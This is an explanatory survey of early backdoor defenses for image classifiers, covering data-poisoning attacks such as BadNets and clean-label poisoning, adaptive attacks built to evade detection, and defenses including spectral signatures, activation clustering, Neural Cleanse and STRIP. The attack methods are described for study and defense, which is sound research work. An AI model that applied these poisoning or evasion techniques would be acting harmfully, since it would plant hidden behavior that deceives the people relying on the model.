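# Early backdoor defenses for image classifiers and what they showed about finding hidden behavior in neural networks

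## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender examine?

A backdoor in a neural network, sometimes called a trojan, is behavior that somebody has trained or written into the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep networks in 2017, mostly in image classifiers, and five defenses followed in 2018 and 2019: fine-pruning, spectral signatures, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Researchers still use these defenses. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 and found that STRIP and fine-pruning were the second and third most common baselines for new methods.

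### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a long list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Inside, the function consists of layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. For layer $i$ as a whole,

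$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ the non-linear function; $a_0$ is the image itself. The activations of a late layer are the network's representation of the image.

During training, a program adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of training examples. A large network has millions of weights, and no single one has a meaning that a person could identify by looking at it. Users therefore judge a network by its accuracy on held-out images, which are labelled images not used in training.

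### The stop-sign attack

Training is expensive, so many users hand it to a cloud service or download a network that someone else has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied how a dishonest supplier could put a backdoor in such a network. The user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. The backdoor has to be in the weights alone. Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker can put it there through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns.

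Their most realistic case was a system for recognizing U.S. traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, here a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and a target label, the class that triggered images should receive. Here it is "speed limit".
2. The attacker copies some training images of stop signs, pastes the square onto each sign at a matching scale, and labels the copies "speed limit".
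3. The attacker trains the network on the original images and the copies together.

The training procedure is ordinary. In the poisoned data, every stop sign with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit", so responding to the square reduces the loss, and training adjusts the weights to do so.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. A network trained without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 90.0%, and the network with the yellow-square backdoor had 89.3%. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The attack success rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop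 sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Some damage does not show in the averages. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user might well have noticed this by comparing it with an honest network, but users who outsource training because they cannot do it themselves will rarely have one. There was almost no damage on an easier task, recognizing handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 pairs of source digit and target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

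Further training did not reliably remove the behavior either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored U.S. network on clean images of Swedish signs, the new network had 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a counterpart without the backdoor. The researchers also found three groups of neurons in the U.S. network's last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, a finding that became the starting point of fine-pruning.

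Papers define attack success rate differently, so their figures are not always comparable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes test images that already belong to the target class, since those could count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. Some attackers have no target label and want any wrong answer. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the success rate for these attacks as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs.

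### Why a held-out test set does not reveal it

A held-out test set contains only clean images, and a successful backdoor barely changes how the network classifies them. A larger test set does not help, because the extra images are also clean. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a network if its accuracy on the test set reaches a threshold, so one of the attacker's two explicit goals is to meet that threshold.

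A tester could add triggers to the test images, but would have to guess them, and a trigger can have any shape, color, size and position. Nine grey-scale pixels in one known corner allow $256^9$ patterns, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. This count overstates the difficulty, because some of these patterns would be close enough to the real trigger to set off the backdoor. However, a tester does not know the corner or the size.

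Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which researchers had studied for longer. An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully computed change that makes a network misclassify it. The network need not have been tampered with, because the attacker exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, usually by computing a new change for each image. With a backdoor, the attacker first picks a convenient pattern, such as a sticker, and then makes the network respond to it, so the same pattern works on many images.

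The line between backdoors and adversarial examples is not sharp. A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that fools a clean network, one with no backdoor, on many images. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect although nobody put it there. They note that the patch's appearance depends on the network, whereas an attacker can choose any trigger, and that a trigger usually has a much higher success rate. Because clean networks also have patterns that force a label, a defender who finds one has not proved an attack.

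Backdoor attacks are also related to poisoning that only lowers accuracy, in which the attacker corrupts training data so that the model performs badly in general. A held-out test set can reveal this damage. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training that poisoned 10% of the data and caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time, which validation would have revealed. Defenses against this kind of poisoning often look for training examples that hurt performance. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out that this approach fails against backdoors because the harm appears only on triggered inputs, and the defender has none to test with.

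### A definition and its limits

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces "unexpected behavior if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input". This means that adding the trigger to an image of any class makes the model output the target label, and that without the trigger the model behaves normally. The definition excludes simple mislabelling, such as training a face recognizer to label one picture of Barack Obama "Bill Gates".

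Neither half holds strictly. The "if" fails for source-specific triggers, which work only on inputs from certain classes. Wang and colleagues have in mind input-agnostic triggers, which work on any input, whatever its true class. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *STRIP* that an attacker who wants to confine a trigger to certain classes must also train on triggered images of the other classes with their correct labels. Otherwise, the network learns to respond to the trigger on everything. Gu and colleagues describe no such images for the single-target attack in BadNets, so Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) are probably premature in classifying it as source-specific in *Deep Learning Backdoors*. They call it a "partial backdoor" because the attacker poisons images of only one class. Gu and colleagues measured this attack's success only on stop signs, so it is unclear whether their yellow square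 would also have made the network classify a warning sign as a speed limit.

The "only if" in the definition does not always hold. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the attacker's trigger can activate the same backdoor. The definition is still a good working description of what the attacker is trying to build, and the early defenses rely on it.

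### Two kinds of attacker

What a defender can examine depends on which parts of the training process the attacker controlled. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume an attacker who only supplies data. For example, a company might train its own network on images that it collected from the web or paid strangers to label, some of which are poisoned. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) allows the attacker to know the architecture and the training algorithm, but not to run the training. Chen and colleagues let the attacker change only a fraction of the training examples and their labels. A small fraction can be enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, Tran and colleagues needed as few as 250 poisoned images to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger. The defender's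 advantage in this setting is that the poisoned images are in the training set, so a defender who can find them can delete them and train the network again.

Fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP assume an attacker who trains the model or alters it afterwards. Liu and colleagues allow this attacker to add any number of poisoned examples, change the training procedure in any way and even set weights by hand. The only restriction is that the attacker cannot access the user's held-out data. Wang and colleagues add the case of a third party who takes a finished model, inserts a backdoor and posts the result online as an improved version. The user then receives only the model. Even a user who supplied the training data cannot find the poisoned images by inspecting it, because the attacker added them later and does not return them. Gao and colleagues conclude that spectral signatures and activation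 clustering are ineffective in this setting.

The stronger attacker therefore also leaves the defender with less to examine. Guo and colleagues call the two situations partial control and full control. They observe that defenses that inspect a finished model or its inputs can be used in both situations, while defenses that inspect training data require that the defender, or someone the defender trusts, did the training. More recent classifications group defenses by when they operate. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), for instance, distinguishes defenses that act before training, during training, after training, and on incoming inputs once the model is in use.

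### Detecting, identifying, removing

Wang and colleagues set themselves three goals, though most defenses achieve only one or two of them. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether one exists and, if so, which label it targets. Identifying it means recovering the trigger. Removing it means making the trigger ineffective without reducing accuracy on clean images.

Detection methods also differ in what they check. Neural Cleanse checks the model as a whole, spectral signatures and activation clustering flag individual training examples, and STRIP checks each input as it arrives. A STRIP alarm suggests that the model has a backdoor, but the absence of alarms is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

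Wang and colleagues argue that a user who detects a backdoor may still need to remove it rather than discard the model, because there may be no other supplier for an unusual task, and a user without the original training data cannot retrain from scratch. A defender can also attempt removal without detection. Fine-pruning treats any model from an untrusted source, whether or not there is evidence of a backdoor, an approach that Gao and colleagues call blind removal in their 2020 review. The same group objected in the STRIP paper that most deployed models are benign, so the effort and any loss of accuracy fall mainly on models without backdoors. However, because blind removal does not depend on detection, an attacker cannot avoid it by hiding the backdoor from a detector.

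The table sets out what each defense requires and what it does.

| Defense | Authors | Date | What the defender must hold | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Liu and colleagues | May 2018 | Finished model, including its weights; clean samples | Removes a backdoor without first detecting it |
| Spectral signatures | Tran and colleagues | November 2018 | Training data; an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | Detects poisoned examples; removes the backdoor by retraining without them |
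| Activation clustering | Chen and colleagues | November 2018 | Training data; no trusted clean samples needed | Detects poisoned examples; then repairs the model |
| Neural Cleanse | Wang and colleagues | 2019 | Finished model; clean labelled samples | Detects the backdoor, identifies its trigger and removes it |
| STRIP | Gao and colleagues | 2019 | Finished model, outputs only; clean samples; incoming inputs | Detects triggered inputs while the model is in use |

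## Can poisoned training examples be found by how the network represents them?

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Tran et al. and Chen et al. did this by comparing the representations that a network forms after training on the poisoned data. Comparing pixels works poorly because a sticker covers only a small part of an image, and clean images of the same class differ from one another much more than that. A backdoored network, however, labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign itself, and gives a stop sign with a yellow square sticker the same label because of the sticker. If the late layers reflect this difference, the poisoned images will form a separate group among the training images of the target class. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) later named this the latent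 separability assumption.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method requires an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of poisoned examples in a class. It works as follows.

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. For each class, record the representation $R(x_i)$ of every training image $x_i$ with that label, taken from a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average $\hat{R}$ from each representation.
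4. Find the direction $v$ along which these centered representations vary most. In the language of linear algebra, $v$ is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
5. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its position along that direction: $\tau_i = ((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v)^2$.
6. Remove the share $1.5\varepsilon$ of images with the highest scores from each class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

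The defender does not know the target label, so the method removes images from every class. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 5%, it deletes about 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the deleted images are clean. The deletions had little effect on clean accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%.

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma about when the direction $v$ will expose the poison. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. It is sufficient that

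$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

There is then a threshold with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images below it. With $\sigma = 1$, the averages must be about 11 units apart at 5% poison (a squared distance of 120) and about 7.7 units apart at 10% (a squared distance of 60).

This happens because a gap between two groups creates variance along the line that joins them. That variance equals $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times the squared distance between the groups. At 5% poison and a squared distance of 120, it is 5.7, while the variation within the groups contributes at most 1 in any direction. The direction of greatest variance therefore has to lie close to the line between the groups. Fewer poisoned images create less variance, so they have to be further from the clean images for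 the method to find them. The lemma does not prove that a trained network will put the groups that far apart.

In CIFAR-10 experiments by Tran and colleagues, the method usually separated poisoned images from clean ones well enough to stop the attack. They used small triggers (a single pixel, an X or an L) and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. Its weakest result was with airplanes labelled as birds, where 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. Even there, retraining after removal cut attack success from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of triggered airplanes that a network trained on clean data labels as birds. Incomplete removal can evidently still work, here presumably because 57 images were too few to teach the network the trigger.

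The same calculation failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label of a poisoned image. To test whether a more varied class would hide the poison, they merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and poisoned it with images of automobiles. The method found every poisoned image.

### Activation clustering

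Chen and colleagues looked for two groups directly. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training image and sorted them by label. They then used independent component analysis to reduce each image's activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are very many dimensions. Finally, they ran two-means clustering, which splits the points into two groups by assigning each point to the nearer of two centers.

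This always produces two clusters, including in a class without poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests to decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned:

- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. Clean images mostly receive the label they had, while poisoned ones mostly receive the label of their true class. The score is the number of images that keep their label divided by the number that go to the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.
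- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85 in nearly every case. This test is fast, but the defender has to assume that poison makes up only a small part of the class.
- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how distinct the two clusters are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored higher, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold was fully reliable.

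Chen and colleagues recommended reclassification, although it requires training another network. Their clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when 10% of the images were poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, worse than calling every image clean. They also found all the poisoned examples in a set of traffic signs and in a set of movie reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

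Correcting the labels of the poisoned images and continuing to train on them repaired one backdoored digit classifier. This took 14 passes over those images, compared with 80 passes over the full data to train a new network. The error on a test set of clean and triggered images fell from about a third to at most 1.6% for the digits reported.

Chen and colleagues attributed these results to the poisoned images' resemblance to their true class. To remain accurate, the network has to represent stop signs differently from speed-limit signs, so a stop sign mislabeled as a speed-limit sign will stand out among real ones. To avoid this, an attacker who only supplies data would have to make the network represent the two alike without controlling its architecture or training. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" under these conditions, though they called for further work.

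### When the poison is not the largest source of variation

Spectral signatures can fail against an existing kind of attack when fewer images are poisoned. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested it against a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 while varying the number of poisoned images. It removed the backdoor completely at 512 images or more but failed between about 64 and 256. In that range it made the attack succeed more often, because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. Tran and colleagues had reported good results with 250 poisoned images, so the number of poisoned images it needs to work probably depends on the trigger and the network.

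The method can fail because it scores images along the direction with the most variance, which may not be the one that separates clean images from poison. Suppose that the clean images have a variance of 25 along one direction, perhaps because the objects face different ways, and a variance of 1 along the direction that separates them from the poison. In the 5% example above, the gap raises the variance along the second direction by 5.7, to 6.7. This is still less than 25, so the method scores images by the way the objects face. The lemma still holds, but its $\sigma^2$ has to cover the largest variance in any direction, which raises the required distance from 11 to about 55.

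Hayase and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the average and variances of the clean images alone, using robust statistics, which remain accurate when a small part of the data is corrupted. They then rescaled the representations so that the clean images vary equally in all directions, which makes the gap stand out. In the example, both clean variances become 1 and the separating direction has the most variance.

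The SPECTRE defense removed the one-pixel backdoor at every number of poisoned images tested. It also worked against attacks that use different pixels in different poisoned images, which spread the poison over several directions in the network's representations. With two pixels and 250 poisoned images, scoring the rescaled data along only the top direction left 97 poisoned images in the training set, while a score that combined several directions left 30.

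Each representation had 4,096 numbers, however, and robust estimation in so many dimensions needs far more examples than a CIFAR-10 class contains. Hayase and colleagues had to reduce the number of dimensions first, and in one test the defense failed completely when they kept a moderate number, 60. They added a procedure to choose the number automatically.

### Poison with correct labels

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on wrong labels, and so does finding poison by looking at the images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by how poorly each label fit its image. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 worst, and a person could see at once that their labels were wrong.

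In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person. The simplest version adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, but it does not work well. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 25% of the target class this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network can already classify these images correctly without the trigger, so training on them does little to make it learn the trigger.

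Turner and colleagues concluded that the attack needs images that a person can still recognize but are hard for the network to classify by their ordinary features. The trigger is then easier to learn than those features. With such images, 75 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. When the researchers removed the trigger from these images, the trained network misclassified them, which confirms that it was relying on the trigger.

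Correctly labelled poisoned images get past human inspection, but they can still stand out in the network's representation. When Qi and colleagues tested this attack, the poisoned images formed a visible group, and SPECTRE removed all of them. An attack that makes the network depend heavily on the trigger also gives the poisoned images a strong feature in common. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of them, but the retrained network still had an attack success rate of 40.8%. Since Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images by default, only about eight would have remained on average. For this attack, a few images apparently do much more harm than the 57 mislabelled airplanes did.

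*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) also dropped the assumption that the trigger is present in the training data. Its poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger, and the attacker shows the trigger only once the network is in use. Saha and colleagues studied the case where a user takes a network trained by someone else and retrains its last layer to distinguish two kinds of object. On images with the trigger, a clean network was 98.7% accurate and a poisoned one was 43.7% accurate. The poisoned network was still 98.2% accurate on clean images.

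Saha and colleagues ran the spectral signatures defense directly on the target class, so it did not have to identify that class. The class contained 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and the defense removed 135 images for each of ten pairs of classes. In eight pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were. Random selection would have removed about 15 poisoned images per pair. In most pairs, the poisoned images were therefore less unusual than the clean ones along the direction the method examined. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images.

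This result does not fully answer Chen and colleagues, who assumed an attacker with no influence over how the network represents images. In Saha and colleagues' main experiments, the victim retrained only the last layer, so the attacker knew the representation in advance. In a comparison with a different starting layer, retraining three layers instead of one raised accuracy on triggered images from 50.4% to 64.6%, so the attack became weaker but still worked. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended clean-label attacks to training images produced by a generative model.

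### Poison designed to avoid separation

Tan and Shokri showed in 2020 that an attacker who controls training can make a network represent poisoned and clean images similarly. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who only supplies data could do the same.

They first confirmed that latent separability held for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, then designed two attacks to break it. They reasoned that poisoned images separate because the network learns a very strong signal for the trigger, which overrides everything else in the image. They therefore chose poisoned data that makes the network less likely to rely on the trigger alone. The table gives the attack success rate after each defense and, in parentheses, the share of poisoned images that the defense removed. The blended attack lays a faint picture over the whole image.

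| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 1.3% (98.0%) | 1.1% (100%) | 0.8% (100%) |
| Blended | 89.0% | 58.6% (53.8%) | 87.8% (0%) | 5.7% (96.4%) |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 40.8% (94.4%) | 62.2% (33.3%) | 1.6% (100%) |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 96.4% (62.9%) | 65.2% (33.1%) | 1.7% (100%) |
| Adaptive, blended trigger | 76.5% | 62.0% (13.3%) | 76.0% (0%) | 69.0% (6.9%) |
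| Adaptive, patch trigger | 97.5% | 93.1% (10.0%) | 97.5% (0%) | 94.8% (0%) |

The two defenses from 2018 were unreliable even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Activation clustering likely struggled partly because poisoned images made up only about 3% of the class in these tests, while Chen and colleagues had tested 10% or more. With so few poisoned images, two-means clustering may split the clean images instead. SPECTRE worked against all six existing attacks but neither of the adaptive ones.

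The adaptive attacks reduced the separation, but the two groups still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best dividing boundary. The attacks also became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who only supplies data can make the groups indistinguishable. Their results do show that Chen and colleagues were too optimistic, because these attackers had no control over training and the victim trained the whole network from scratch.

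### Choosing the settings

Researchers also apply spectral signatures to language models that work with program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the defense performs badly on these models because of the method itself or because of how people configure it. The models wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and the backdoor made them write a fixed false description whenever the code contained a trigger. The study tested three kinds of trigger, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training examples poisoned. Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded every time.

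Other settings worked better than the usual ones in six of the nine cases. In one case at 5% poison, attack success was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with better ones. At 10% poison with the same kind of trigger, attack success was still 99% with the best settings. No configuration worked in every case. The defense needed to examine ten or more directions at 1% poison, but did slightly better with three or fewer at higher rates. In a small test at 1% poison on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, better settings halved the success of two attacks and had no effect on the third.

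Le and colleagues identified the best settings by measuring attack success. A real defender can't do this without the trigger, so they need another way to choose. Researchers have often judged defenses by the share of poisoned examples removed, but this predicted attack success poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining examples that are clean predicted it better, at 0.76. A defender can't calculate either number without knowing which examples are poisoned, so these measures mainly help researchers compare defenses on attacks they created themselves.

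### Triggers and ordinary features

Guo and colleagues observed in their survey that each defense targets a specific class of attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, without changing the labels. The trained network tended to classify other objects as cats when they had a hat. Such a dataset isn't clearly wrong, since some cats do wear hats in photographs. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary network answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely.

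Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature that helps predict a label. One possible assumption is latent separability, which means that the network's representations of poisoned and clean images can be separated. Other assumptions are about the trigger's size or shape, or how the poisoned images affect accuracy. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions.

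They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on images with a certain feature, measured against their training labels, when $k$ other images with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the improvement from one more such image:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

A successful backdoor has to be strong in this sense at some $k$, because a network trained without poisoned images does not respond to the trigger, while one trained with them responds reliably. If a natural feature were stronger, the attacker could have used it to greater effect. The assumption is therefore harder to evade than latent separability, because weakening the trigger to escape detection also makes it less effective.

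Measuring strength takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the data for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10. After they removed the images their method flagged and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images for all eight attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The assumption initially failed for one attack because the data contained so much poison that additional poisoned images made no difference, so they repeated the measurement with smaller parts of the data.

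In the same experiments, spectral signatures did worse than Tran and colleagues had found. The retrained network classified at most 31% of triggered images correctly in three of the four attacks with wrong labels, but 72% to 86% in the four clean-label attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and used different attacks, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Tran and colleagues' poisoned images may have been easier to recognize as a group because they came from a single class.

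Even a reliable measurement of a feature's strength would not show that someone had tampered with the data. If hats were the strongest feature among the cat photographs, the defender would still need to know something about how the photographs were collected to decide whether to delete the ones with hats.

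## Can the trigger be recovered from the model or noticed in use?

A user who has only the finished model can still exploit its response to the trigger. Neural Cleanse uses optimization to search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor, a method called trigger inversion. STRIP instead checks incoming images for signs of the trigger.

### Searching for a shortcut

In an ordinary network, a single pattern that turns every image into a "speed limit" usually has to cover much of the image. In a backdoored network, a small sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut into the target class. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest pattern that makes the network give label $i$ to any image. If the trigger $T$ has target label $t$, they expect that

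$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i.$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every image, because the trigger is itself such a pattern. The second is an assumption, which holds only if the attacker keeps the trigger small and the other labels have no shortcuts of a similar size.

To search for the smallest pattern, Neural Cleanse represents a trigger as a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The pattern contains colors, and the mask contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The image with the trigger is

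$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $x_{i,j,c}$ is the value of color channel $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern into it. For a suspected target label $y_t$, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification loss, calculated as if $y_t$ were the correct label, so reducing it pushes the images into that class. The second is the sum of the mask values, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still changed the label of more than 99% of the images. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

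The defender does not know the target label, so they repeat the search for every label. For a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, this took 5.2 hours. Stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison, reduced the time to 1.3 hours.

### Deciding whether a mask is too small

The searches produce one mask size per label, and the defender has to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose that a network has ten labels with mask sizes of 55, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 and 12. The median is 60.5. The distances from the median range from 0.5 to 48.5, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then

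$$\frac{|12 - 60.5|}{1.4826 \times 2.5} \approx 13.$$

The threshold is 2, so the method flags this label. The next smallest mask, 55, has an index of only 1.5. Medians work well here because one extreme value barely affects them. With a mean and standard deviation, the mask of 12 would inflate the standard deviation to about 15 and be only three standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They backdoored four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognizers from the earlier Trojan Attack, whose trigger is designed to activate particular neurons strongly. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2.

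The method was less accurate at identifying the target label. In the backdoored model trained on the YouTube Face dataset, it flagged the right label but also 23 uninfected ones, and in one of the Trojan Attack models it wrongly flagged one label. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a problem, since these labels were easier to attack and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The false flags would still mislead a defender who wants to know the attacker's goal.

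### Using the recovered trigger

The recovered patterns activated the backdoor at least 97.5% of the time, but they were not copies of the attackers' triggers. In the BadNets models, they appeared in the right place and were somewhat smaller, with a mask size of 171 instead of 576 in the most extreme case. In the Trojan Attack models, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were much smaller, with mask sizes of 311 and 574 instead of about 3,500. The search finds a small pattern that activates the backdoor, and the attacker's pattern may be larger than necessary.

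An approximate trigger can be enough to remove the backdoor. In unlearning, the defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them. For most models, Wang and colleagues did this for one pass over a tenth of the training data, adding the trigger to a fifth of those images. Attack success fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Unlearning worked even on the Trojan Attack models, although fine-tuning on clean images alone worked nearly as well on those models.

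Wang and colleagues also used the recovered trigger to filter inputs, flagging images that strongly activated the same neurons as the recovered trigger. At a 5% false alarm rate, the filter missed less than 2% of triggered images in the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models, probably because the recovered triggers activated largely different neurons than the original triggers did.

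### Checking inputs with STRIP

If someone blends a photograph of a dog with a photograph of a ship, a network will usually become unsure what it sees. If the dog photograph contains a strong trigger, the network will probably still give the target label with confidence. Gao and colleagues therefore blend each incoming image with $N$ clean images and calculate the average entropy of the predictions:

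$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the network gives class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. The entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one class every time, and about 3.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. STRIP flags an image if its entropy is below a threshold.

This formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend. It does not measure whether the network gives different blends different labels, although Gao and colleagues explain the method partly in those terms. A network that confidently labeled the blends "3", "5" and "0" would also have an entropy near zero. This may be why the method had more difficulty with handwritten digits than with photographs. Clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2, compared with about 1 for CIFAR-10, so the entropies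 of clean and triggered images were closer together.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a triggered image. They calculate the entropy of many clean images, fit a normal distribution to the results, and choose an acceptable share of false alarms. The threshold is the entropy below which that share of the distribution falls. In one CIFAR-10 test, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so a 1% false alarm rate put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27.

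At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP caught all of the 2,000 triggered images in four of the five main tests, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that a 1% false alarm rate always kept misses below 1%. Allowing 3% false alarms reduced the misses in that test to 0.75%.

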